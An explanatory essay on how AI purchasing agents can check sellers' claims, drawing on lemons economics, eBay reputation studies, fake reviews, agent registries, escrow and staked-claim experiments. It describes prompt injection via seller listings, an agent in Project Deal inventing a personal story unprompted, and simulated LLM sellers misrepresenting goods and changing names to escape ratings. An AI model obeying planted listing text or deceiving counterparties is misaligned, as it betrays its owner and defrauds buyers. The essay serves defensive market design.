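# How AI purchasing agents should verify sellers' claims about data and goods

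## Why sellers' claims are hard to trust

A purchasing agent is an AI system that finds, evaluates and buys things for a person or firm. Someone asks it for a used bicycle under $100, or for ten thousand labelled photographs of crop disease, and it searches listings, questions sellers, haggles and pays. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes agents that compare thousands of options at once and bargain with several sellers in parallel. Some agents belong to the buyer and others to the platform that hosts the sale, which has reasons to steer its agent towards its own offers. Both kinds get much of their information about an item from its seller. Verification means checking a seller's claim against evidence that the seller does not control.

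In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a small market of this kind among its staff, described in *Project Deal* (2026). The company gave 69 employees $100 each, and its model Claude interviewed them briefly about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary English on the office messaging system, without human approval. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. In parallel runs, some people had a weaker model. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling and $38 when the weaker one was. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent seem not to have noticed their disadvantage.

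Project Deal shows that agents can trade, but it is weak evidence about trust. The sellers were colleagues, they handed the goods over in person, and Anthropic did not set out to make the market adversarial. Even so, one agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog made up an inconsequential story about having just moved house, though nobody had asked it to lie.

### Akerlof's argument

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) explained how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. His example was used cars. After a year of driving a car, its owner has a fair idea whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but a buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which benefits owners of bad cars more than owners of good ones.

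Akerlof's model is easier to follow with his numbers scaled up. Suppose the quality of the items in a market is spread evenly from 0 to 100. An owner values an item at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. The owner of an item of quality 70 will sell it for 70 or more, and it is worth 105 to a buyer. Every item is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so if everyone could see quality and buyers had enough money, every item would be sold.

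Now suppose buyers cannot see quality and the going price is 60. Owners of anything better than 60 keep it, so the items on offer run from 0 to 60 and average 30. A buyer who understands this values a random one at 1.5 × 30 = 45 and will not pay 60. If the price falls to 45, the owners of items between 45 and 60 also withdraw, the average drops to 22.5, and a buyer values that at 33.75. The same thing happens at 33.75 and at each lower price. At any price *p* up to 100, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which a buyer values at 0.75*p*, less than the price. Raising the price above 100 does not help, because every item is already on offer at 100, and a buyer values their average quality of 50 at 75. No trade takes place at any price.

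The buyers in this example judge the average quality correctly and refuse to pay more than it is worth. The owners of good items suffer because they cannot prove what they have. This is why Akerlof counted the loss of honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the money sellers cheat buyers out of. In the example, the lost trade costs an average of 25 per item, half of the average quality of 50, even though no one is cheated.

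Whether the market collapses completely depends on the numbers. Buyers who valued items at least twice as much as their owners did would keep buying. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written to explain that year's economics prize, describes a simpler market with only two qualities of goods. There, the owners of good items leave if they value them above what an average item is worth to a buyer. Suppose a good item is worth 80 to its owner and 100 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth 30 to a buyer and less to its owner. The good sellers then leave once bad items make up more than about 29% of the stock, and the bad items keep selling. So a lemons market can shrink to its worst goods without disappearing. Verification can also be useful without catching every liar. In this example, getting the share of bad items back under about 29% would be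 enough to make honest selling worthwhile again.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) extends the argument from cars to AI agents that hire other AI agents. For example, a planning agent needs help with a contract review and finds an agent in a public registry that advertises the right skill, summarising the clauses on which party compensates the other for losses. The hired agent runs on a smaller and cheaper model, and it writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably keep track of which party is which. Asking the agent how good it is wouldn't solve the problem, because its answer would be another advertisement.

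### What a buyer can find out, and when

Akerlof's problem is adverse selection, in which bad offers drive out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart before paying. Moral hazard is a seller's temptation to deliver less than promised once the deal is made. (Usage is loose, and Akerlof himself notes a broad sense of "moral hazard" that covers both.) A firm that sells a feed of wholesale food prices could present either problem. If the historical prices are wrong and the firm knows it, the buyer faces adverse selection, and checking a sample before paying might expose the errors. If the history is accurate but the firm stops updating the feed after collecting a year's subscription, that is moral hazard. No sample could have revealed this in advance, so the buyer needed some leverage over the seller after paying.

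Goods also differ in when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can judge before purchase from those revealed only through use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after use. Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, point out that a restaurant meal has all three. The diner can see the price on the menu and judge the taste by eating, but never learns whether the vegetables were organic.

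| Type of good | When the buyer can judge it | Physical example | Dataset example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search good | Before paying | A coat in a shop | A table of postcodes with a preview of its columns and format |
| Experience good | After buying and using it | A bottle of wine | Labelled photographs, whose accuracy shows once the buyer trains a model on them |
| Credence good | Not even after use | Tuna with a dolphin-friendly label | Medical records with a statement that every patient consented |

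The term "credence good" has a second meaning that also matters for data. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, use it for cases where the seller is also the expert who decides what the customer needs. A driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. Similarly, a data vendor might advise a firm to license a larger dataset than its task requires. The firm's model would work, so the firm would not notice that a smaller dataset would have been enough. How well AI agents trade in markets like this is still an open question, according to *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026).

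Most purchases mix the three types, so sorting a listing's claims is probably more useful to an agent than sorting the goods. The photographs of crop disease have a file format (search), labels that are right or wrong (experience) and a history of who took them and under what rights (credence). Other buyers' opinions help least with credence claims. Lantzy and colleagues read 158 Yelp reviews and found that reviews of doctors and mechanics contained more unsupported claims than reviews of hairdressers and house cleaners. The customers gave opinions on matters they had no way to judge. With data, even search claims are harder to check before buying than they seem, since a buyer who has seen the whole dataset may no longer need to pay for it, a difficulty known as Arrow's paradox.

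*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when an honest seller can prove its honesty, using hiring as its example. Some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. Education does not make workers more productive in this example, but *y* units of it cost the weaker workers *y* and the stronger ones only *y*/2. Suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers get no education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and stronger workers get *y\** units if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so any *y\** between 1 and 2 separates the groups. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would choose the same amount and employers would learn nothing from it. Most claims in a listing are similarly uninformative, because a dishonest seller can write "one careful owner" as easily as an honest one. *Honesty, lemons, and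 symbolic signals* (Streb and Torrens, 2012) counts language turning into cheap talk as a further cost of dishonesty in a lemons market. A money-back guarantee does carry information, because dishonest sellers have to pay out on it much more often than honest ones.

### What changes when the buyer is an AI agent

The most obvious change is that agents make reading and comparing much easier. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents to lower the costs of search, communication and contracting, but also expect congestion and new ways of obscuring prices. Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026) argue in *Paying to Know* that matching a buyer to a product then stops being the hard part, while trustworthy information about the product stays scarce. They imagine an agent looking for a used hatchback under £9,000. It pays £0.25 for a digest of the service history, then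 £1.50 for a fuller file with diagnostic codes, then small fees to registries that record write-offs and unpaid loans. It puts about £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car passes all these checks. The prices are invented, and this is a position paper that isn't based on a working market, but its diagnosis seems right. Akerlof's buyer never lacked time to read advertisements, and reading a thousand more would leave the valuation at 0.75*p*. An agent's extra reading helps only when it covers records that the seller did not write. Sellers have language models too, so a liar can now easily produce a detailed and knowledgeable description, which may once have required some actual knowledge.

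Agents also cannot physically inspect goods. The buyer of the folding bike in Project Deal could at least look it over when meeting the seller, a colleague. An agent that buys from a stranger in another city must rely on photographs, documents and whatever it can pay someone to check in person. Agents are better placed to inspect data, because software can open a sample, count the duplicates and test the labels faster than any person could. But an agent is no better placed than a person to find out whether the patients in a medical dataset consented.

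A less familiar problem is that many buyers may now be copies of a few models, so a lie that fools one may be more likely to fool the next than it would be among human customers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on a leaderboard of 71 models, compared with one third by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across different companies and designs. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. At the level of correlation between different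 model families, ten agents would still have the power of only about 2.2.

These figures come from exam questions and forecasts, so they don't show how often a fraudulent listing would deceive a buyer. But blind spots that overlap in those tasks probably overlap in shopping too. A description that fools one copy of a model will then probably fool most of the others, so approval from ten such buyers would be little better evidence than approval from one. A dishonest seller can also test the wording privately on a copy of the same model before posting it.

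*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real market by simulating trading in a single stock, with Claude and Gemini models among the traders. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the stock's true value more closely as their share of the trading grew. But when every agent read the same commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, the pricing error grew with the models' share, reaching five to seven times the baseline when the models were the only traders. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the false evidence from the effect of the instruction.

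A purchasing agent's language model receives its owner's instructions and a seller's listing as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts the agent should obey. A seller can add a line telling the agent that cheaper offers are fraudulent or that the owner has already approved the purchase. A human shopper would find such a line odd and ignore it, but an agent may comply. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic names it among the risks of agent commerce, and researchers have tried it on simulated shoppers, including in the Magentic Marketplace experiments. Unlike an ordinary lie, prompt injection can work without deceiving the agent about the goods, so an agent that checked every factual claim in a listing could still obey instructions planted there.

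### Five views of what should protect the buyer

Akerlof ended by describing how people already dealt with uncertainty about quality, through guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences. AI buyers have no such settled practice yet, and there are roughly five views on what they should rely on. One view favours reputation, a public record of past buyers' ratings, reasoning that a seller who cheats today loses customers tomorrow. A second would have a third party hold the payment in escrow until the buyer confirms delivery, or have sellers put down a deposit that they forfeit if a claim proves false. A third wants the agent to inspect the goods, or a sample of the data, before it pays. A fourth relies on the agent's own judgement about what to believe and what to check. Buyers need this judgement in the simulated market of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), where one deceiver runs several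 seller identities and each buyer must bid or pass. The last relies on the law and the agent's owner, with sellers liable for what they deliver and a human approving important purchases.

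## The case for reputation systems

The case for reputation systems rests on the fact that most sellers a purchasing agent meets hope to sell again, unlike Akerlof's car owners, who each sell one car. Buyers discover whether a seller's claims are true by using what they bought, and their ratings warn the next customers, so nobody has to check the claims in advance. Ratings can therefore help with claims that inspection cannot verify. For example, a firm choosing a feed of food prices can find out whether last year's subscribers received their updates.

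### When honesty pays

Suppose a seller makes one sale per period. An honest sale brings a profit of 4, while a false sale, in which the seller delivers something worse than it described, brings 6. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a profit of 1 next period is worth today. This factor is low for sellers who are impatient or likely to go out of business. If a seller is always honest, its profits are worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ) today.

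If buyers report every false sale and nobody buys from a cheat again, cheating earns 6 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays when 4/(1 − δ) is at least 6, which means δ must be at least 1/3. Most businesses that expect to be operating next month would meet that condition.

If a cheating seller can return under a new name after one idle period, it can earn 6, then 0, then 6 again, and so on, which is worth 6/(1 − δ²) in total. Since 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), honesty is at least as profitable when 4(1 + δ) is at least 6, so δ must be at least 1/2. If the cheat can return instantly and buyers treat its new name like any other, it earns 6 in every period while an honest seller earns 4, so cheating is more profitable however patient the seller is.

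Sellers also have less incentive to be honest when lies go unreported. Suppose buyers notice and report a false sale with probability *p*, and a reported cheat never sells again. Constant cheating is then worth 6/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)), and honesty pays when δ is at least 1/(1 + 2*p*). This threshold is 1/2 if buyers report half of all false sales, and about 0.83 if they report one in ten. For credence claims, *p* is close to zero, so ratings do almost nothing to deter cheating.

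The incentive also depends on nobody knowing which sale will be the last. Suppose everyone knows that a seller will close after its tenth sale. No later customer can punish a lie in the tenth sale, so the seller lies and takes 6 instead of 4. Buyers expect this, so they refuse to pay for the promised quality in the tenth sale whatever happened in the ninth. The seller then has nothing to lose by lying in the ninth sale, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. An uncertain closing date restores the incentive, because another sale is always possible. But a seller who secretly plans to leave can still run an exit scam by building up trust, taking a last round of payments and disappearing.

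### Evidence from eBay

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) tested whether buyers pay more to a seller with a good reputation. Over twelve weeks, a postcard dealer with a net feedback score above 2,000 listed matched pairs of vintage postcard lots. One lot in each pair was randomly assigned to his usual name and the other to one of seven new names. Across 198 pairs, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names sold 56%. The researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established name 8.1% more, or $1.23 on a typical lot of about $15.

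The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Returning customers may also explain part of the premium, since bidders on the dealer's established name were more likely to have rated him before. Still, the design removes the main problem with earlier studies, in which sellers with better ratings may simply have had better goods or written better listings.

The researchers then planted one or two complaints on the short records of three new seller names and sold 35 more matched pairs. The complaints had no measurable effect. The sample was small, but the researchers suspected that most buyers looked at the net score beside the listing without opening the comments. Any who did so missed useful information. In eBay data from one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record had trouble with 0.7% of their sales, compared with 2.5% for sellers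 with one earlier negative or neutral rating.

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much stronger reaction to complaints. When a seller received its first negative rating, its sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and did less damage, which may mean that sellers made less effort once they had lost their clean records. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay. Just before leaving, sellers received negative ratings at a higher rate than their lifetime average, as the last-sale argument predicts. Some may have left because bad ratings ruined their business, though, so this doesn't prove that they planned to cheat and leave.

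### Inflated and invented ratings

About half of eBay's buyers left a rating in the period that Resnick and Zeckhauser studied, and only 1% of the ratings of sellers were negative. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis argued in 2015 that a missing rating is informative because many unhappy buyers don't leave one. They therefore measured a seller's positive ratings as a share of all sales. By that measure, a seller with 50 positive ratings from 100 sales looks worse than one with 80, even if neither has any negative ratings.

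Inflated ratings can still separate good sellers from bad ones. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and estimated that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. This is probably the best evidence that reputation can remedy adverse selection. It offers less assurance that a good seller will stay good after those 25 transactions.

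Bought reviews are a more serious problem. In 2022, Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio described how Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the money. Hollenbeck explained in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* that these reviewers write to get past Amazon's filter, so their reviews look authentic. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which fake reviews led people to choose worse products, at a cost of about $0.12 per dollar spent. Teaching shoppers about fake reviews reduced the harm by 44%.

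*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) combines data on Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews with a survey of what shoppers believed about fake reviews. Its simulations suggest that fake reviews shift sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and leave consumers worse off. Most of the loss comes from shoppers who believe the reviews. Shoppers who distrust all ratings also make mistakes, but their distrust forces sellers to compete harder on price, which largely offsets the harm from those mistakes.

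Platforms have less incentive to remove fake reviews than one might expect. A study described in UCLA Anderson Review found that quietly deleting them is the worst policy for Amazon's short-run revenue. The most profitable policy would be to convince the public that enforcement is strict while blocking only enough fake reviews to make that believable. A purchasing agent should therefore give little weight to a platform's own assurance that its ratings are genuine.

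### Cheap names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when anyone can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. They showed that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have a record.

Suppose a cheat can return instantly, but each new name costs *F* in dues, either as a fee or through lower prices on its first sales. With the numbers above, a lie gains 2 now and costs *F* next period, so honesty pays when δ*F* is at least 2. With δ at 0.9, *F* must be at least 2.22, more than half the profit on an honest sale. Honest newcomers have to pay it too, because buyers cannot tell them from returning cheats, and their payment is the social cost in the paper's title.

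The discount on the new names in the postcard experiment looks like dues of this kind. A cheat who started again under a new name would lose about $12 over ten sales, slightly less than the price of one typical lot. The discount may have lasted beyond ten sales, but it would have to last much longer to deter someone who took ten payments and sent nothing.

### What changes when the buyers are agents

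Some of eBay's weaknesses came from human habits that agents don't have to share. An agent can rate every purchase, after testing the goods where software can test them. In the model, raising the share of false sales that are reported from half to all lowers the threshold for δ from 1/2 to 1/3. An agent can also read a seller's whole history before each purchase, so it would see the early complaint that the postcard buyers seem to have missed.

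More ratings do not always mean more evidence, because agents that are copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Agents that read reviews in bulk can also be misled by fake ones. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, which uses Amazon data, argues that AI-written summaries give too much weight to the opinions in fake reviews.

Agents also buy quickly, possibly faster than ratings can appear. With δ at 0.9, an honest seller's future sales are worth 36 today, so cheating one buyer for an extra 2 is not worth losing them. But if 20 agents place orders before the first bad rating appears, lying to all of them gains an extra 40, and the seller does better to cheat them all and leave.

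Names and reviews are also much easier to produce than they were for eBay's sellers. A language model can write a thousand different reviews, and software can open the accounts that post them. One party can secretly run several seller identities, called Sybil sellers, as the deceiver does in Agent Bazaar's simulated market. Losing one of these identities does the party little harm. The same party can also run fake buyers who praise its goods.

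### ERC-8004, a public record of agents' reputations

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for Ethereum, a public ledger (blockchain) that no single company controls. It proposes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a description of what it does. The reputation registry records feedback from clients. The validation registry records checks by third parties, who might rerun a job or verify a cryptographic proof of how the agent did it. Protection is meant to increase with the stakes, so ratings might be enough for ordering a pizza but not for a medical diagnosis.

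A purchasing agent would look up a seller, read its feedback, make the purchase and add a rating. In a later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a rating is a score from 0 to 100 with optional labels and an optional file, which can include proof of payment. The seller had to authorise a client before that client could rate it. *ERC-8004* acknowledged that this would only partly prevent spam, and that fake clients could still inflate a fake agent's reputation. It anticipated that other services would emerge to judge the reviewers.

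The version that went live in January 2026 has no authorisation step, so anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate the agent without having bought anything. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every record on three blockchains up to mid-May 2026, including more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
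|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers' feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from a common source. This doesn't prove fraud, since one company might fund accounts for many genuine users, but very few of the other reviewers' ratings come with evidence of a purchase. Faking a good average is also cheap. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more scores of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about three cents on Base, and the median agent needed only one such score.

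Little money depends on these scores so far. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that few of the ratings come from other agents, so there has been hardly any test of whether agents will rate every purchase. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, adds that the official deployment still lacks the validation registry and that owners can sell an agent's identity along with its ratings. A change of model can also suddenly alter an agent's behaviour while its old ratings stay in place.

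### Making a good name harder to fake

Defenders of reputation can blame these faults on a registry that lets anyone rate for free. One remedy is an entry fee. A fee of 2.22 is a small part of the 40 that a patient, honest seller expects to earn, but it would take more than half the profit of someone who only wants to sell one bicycle. Friedman and Resnick also considered free names that their owners cannot replace. For AI sellers, that would mean tying each name to the person or firm behind the agent. Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend limiting each funder's influence, however many accounts it pays for.

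They also recommend that each rating refer to a real payment or task. This would remove nearly all of the current ratings, but it wouldn't stop reviewers like the refunded ones on Amazon, who really do buy the product. A seller can also buy from itself and lose only the market's commission and fees. With a 10% commission, $1,000 of invented sales costs $100. Without a commission, it costs almost nothing, so proof of payment works best in markets that charge for each sale.

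The most useful reply for a purchasing agent is probably to weigh ratings against the amount at risk. Fifty honest sales at $2 each are weak evidence about a $5,000 order, and a seller planning an exit scam could afford to make them. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score does not by itself limit how much money a buyer's agent may lose. The agent or its owner has to set that limit. In the model, a seller with 36 of future profit to protect has reason to cheat for an extra 50 but not for an extra 2. An agent can limit its risk by keeping its order small compared with the seller's genuine past sales, and by starting with a trial order when the seller is new. A trial order also gives an honest newcomer a way to earn its first rating.

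## The case for escrow, refunds and staked claims

A trial order limits what a buyer can lose, but a seller who cheats on it still keeps the money. Escrow, refund guarantees and staked claims are meant to make a false sale unprofitable. They work on a seller's last sale as well as its first, and changing names does not help a seller whose money is already at risk. In the earlier example, a seller gained an extra 40 by cheating 20 agents before the first bad rating appeared. If a third party held all 20 payments until the buyers had checked the goods, the seller would gain nothing. But someone has to decide whether each claim was true, and needs evidence to do so.

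### Escrow

Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, set out a draft design for escrow between agents. It builds on a blockchain contract from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the e-commerce company Shopify. Suppose a firm's agent buys ten thousand labelled photographs of crop disease for $500. The purchase would go as follows:

1. The seller's side sends a signed offer. It fixes the price, the deadlines, the evidence that will release the money and the time the buyer has to object.
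2. The buyer's agent signs an authorisation, and the $500 moves into the escrow contract.
3. The seller delivers, and the operator of the escrow releases the money to the seller.
4. If the seller cannot deliver, the operator cancels the hold and the $500 goes back to the buyer. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can take the money back once the hold expires.
5. After releasing the money, the operator can still refund some or all of it until a refund period ends.

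The seller has to deliver a few minutes before the hold expires. Without that gap, the buyer might take the money back just after the seller had delivered.

The operator cannot send the money to just anyone, but it decides when to release the money. The evidence it needs before doing so depends on the purchase.

| Typical purchase | What releases the money | Time to object |
|---|---|---|
| Assets on a blockchain | A result that anyone can check on the blockchain | None |
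| Shipped goods, flights | A signed record that the seller's system reported the order as fulfilled | About 24 hours |
| Custom orders, on-site services | The seller's own signed statement | About 72 hours |
| Freelance work and other services judged on quality | The buyer's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling |

For shipped goods, the signed record proves only that the operator's software recorded a report of shipment. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove a parcel left the warehouse. Even proof of shipment wouldn't show what was in the box, so a claim about quality needs the arrangement in the last row, where the seller isn't paid until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules.

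The crop photographs would still pose problems. The firm may discover labelling errors only when it trains a model, weeks after accepting the files. By then, the seller's refund rules determine how much the firm gets back. Buyers can also keep a copy of a dataset they return, so a dishonest buyer could reject good data and use it for free. The operator has a conflict of interest because it earns its fee only when it releases a payment. The design partly offsets this by making the operator pay for refunds that the seller cannot cover.

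This design has no results from real use yet, but some agents already trade through simpler escrow. Xiong and colleagues traced 668 payment records to a single escrow contract on the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace where agents hire one another. The contract pays the seller's agent after deducting fees for the platform and an evaluator.

### Refund guarantees

With a refund guarantee, the platform decides disputes between buyers and sellers. A buyer typically reports that an item never arrived or doesn't match its listing. The platform compares the listing with the delivery record, photographs and messages, then refunds the buyer if it accepts the complaint. It may recover the money from the seller or bear the cost itself.

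*Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) estimated that adding buyer protection to eBay's reputation system raised total welfare by 2.9%. More low-quality sellers left the site, which reduced adverse selection, and sellers' quality improved, which reduced moral hazard. The price premium for sellers with eBay's reputation badge shrank, presumably because buyers needed the badge less once they could get their money back. *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience* (Che, Katayama and colleagues) found a similar pattern in eBay's car auctions, where a warranty raised the price of a car, but by less when the seller had an established reputation. Guarantees therefore seem most valuable to honest sellers who have not yet built a reputation.

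Jin and colleagues (2013) reached the opposite conclusion in a study of Eachnet, an early Chinese equivalent of eBay. They argue that protection makes buyers more trusting, which can attract dishonest sellers and encourage them to cheat more. Their model predicts that trust may fall as a result, and in Eachnet's transaction data, stronger protection led to less favourable evaluations. The two findings are compatible because a guarantee has opposite effects depending on who pays for it. Cheating becomes less profitable if the seller has to repay the money, but if the platform covers the loss, the cheat keeps the payment and the guarantee brings in more customers. An agent that buys under a guarantee should still check the seller, partly to protect later buyers.

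### Staked claims

A refund returns at most what the buyer paid. With a staked claim, also called a truth warrant, the seller can risk more than the price. The seller chooses a claim, such as "at least 95% of these labels are correct", and puts down a deposit, and the listing shows that a deposit backs the claim. A buyer who thinks the claim is false can pay a small fee to challenge it, and an arbiter then examines the goods. If the claim was false, the buyer receives the deposit; otherwise, the seller gets it back and the buyer loses the fee. The deposit therefore costs a liar more than it costs an honest seller, which is the condition Spence described for an informative signal.

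*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market in which AI agents both bought and sold. Each run lasted ten rounds and had ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In each round, a seller had $18 to spend on producing goods of high or low quality, and could advertise either as high quality. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying. Sellers could erase bad ratings by re-entering under a new name. They were told to maximise profit and that they could advertise any quality, but they were not told to cheat.

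A high-quality item cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality item cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Staking a high-quality claim required a deposit of $8, and challenging it cost $1.

| Type of sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, high quality | 8 − 4 = 4 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Honest, low quality | 3 − 2 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Low quality sold as high, no challenge | 8 − 2 = 6 | 4 − 8 = −4 |
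| Low quality sold as high, staked, successful challenge | 6 − 8 = −2 | −4 + 8 − 1 = 3 |

If buyers successfully challenge a share *p* of staked false sales, each false sale earns 6 − 8*p* on average. That is less than the honest profit of 4 when *p* is above 1/4, which is also the threshold in the paper's appendix. But this threshold is per item, and low-quality items are cheaper to make. A seller with $18 can produce nine low-quality items or four high-quality ones. If deposits don't come out of the $18, nine false sales earn 54 − 72*p*, while four honest sales earn 16. Over a whole round, cheating is less profitable than honesty only if buyers successfully challenge more than about 53% of false sales.

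The deposit also equals the $8 price, so a full refund would have cost the cheating seller as much as losing the deposit, provided the buyer kept the item. The experiment had no market with ordinary refunds, so it cannot show whether staked claims work better than a money-back guarantee.

Lei and colleagues ran each version of the market five times, with these average results per run:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and staked claims |
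|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Low-quality items sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Share of sales that were false | 12.8% | 3.0% |

When sellers could stake claims, they cheated less and both sides gained more. In their reasoning, they also wrote more about quality and truthful marketing, while sellers with ratings alone wrote a lot about recovering from bad reviews.

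In the ratings-only market, Lei and colleagues also asked each seller in every round how it would act in five situations. All said they would sell low quality in a final round. In 63% of answers, sellers said they would take a new name to escape bad reviews, and in 43% they would exploit buyers at the start, before any ratings existed. In 23% they would cut prices to build a reputation quickly, and in 16% they would cheat while ratings were delayed. These answers probably overstate what the sellers would do. The question about new names described every seller as having a long record of fraud, whether or not it had one. In the market itself, sellers took a new name in about 11% of decisions.

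### Did the deposits cause the honesty?

The totals in TruthMarketTwin raise some doubt about how the deposits worked. With staked claims, sellers made $84 from 14 false sales, exactly $6 each. A successful challenge to any of these sales would have lowered the total, so either no seller lost a deposit or the published totals leave out lost deposits.

Staking was voluntary, so sellers could also have avoided the penalty. Buyers had so much money that they bought every item on sale in both versions of the market. As the paper's appendix points out, a profit-maximising seller would have made false claims without staking them and kept the full $6. It would have made nine such sales in every round, or 900 per run across all ten sellers. The GPT-4o sellers made only a few dozen, even without deposits. They were far more honest than was profitable. They may have responded more to the description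 of the penalty in their instructions than to the penalty itself, so it might not have deterred a more ruthless seller.

In a real market, deposits would deter such a seller only if buyers refused to pay full price for claims made without a deposit. The appendix shows that this refusal can be stable. If buyers avoid unstaked claims of high quality, honest sellers have a reason to stake theirs, and cheats cannot copy them without losing money. This suggests that when a seller could stake a claim cheaply but chooses not to, a purchasing agent should treat the claim as unproven.

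The size of the effect is uncertain because other results vary. A separate count for the ratings-only market gives 131.6 false listings per run instead of 45.8, with no explanation for the difference. Lei and colleagues also ran markets in which they posted bad news in the sellers' shared channel. Staked claims cut false sales from 7.4 to 0 when the news was about higher platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1.0 when it was about debts. When the news was about a price war, false sales fell only from 9.8 to 8.0, which is well within the variation between runs.

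Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war squeezes the profit from honest sales, but prices in the simulation were fixed, so the message about competitors did not change what any seller could earn. Those few sentences seem to have removed most of the benefit of the deposits. The ratings-only markets also had far fewer false sales with the message (under 10) than without it (45.8). This fall is larger than the one Lei and colleagues credit to staked claims, and it is another sign that these sellers responded to more than their payoffs.

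### An experiment with human buyers

*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on whether people value staked claims. Half of the 250 human buyers used a market with only ratings, and the other half used one that also had staked claims. Each person played up to seven rounds against seven software sellers, for about 5,200 rounds of selling in total. The sellers followed fixed scripts. One was always honest, one always cheated, and another sold good items until it made a sale and then switched to bad ones.

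Staking a claim was associated with about 0.31 more sales per listing and brought a seller's first sale forward by more than three rounds. An extra point of net rating was associated with only 0.16 more sales, although stakes and ratings are measured on different scales. The result supports the idea that deposits help unknown sellers, who have no ratings.

Buyers nevertheless ended up worse off in the market with staked claims. Items with a staked claim cost 12 instead of 10, buyers' budgets stayed the same, and total sales were 11.4% lower. Some people also challenged true claims, hoping to win the deposit, and lost the fee.

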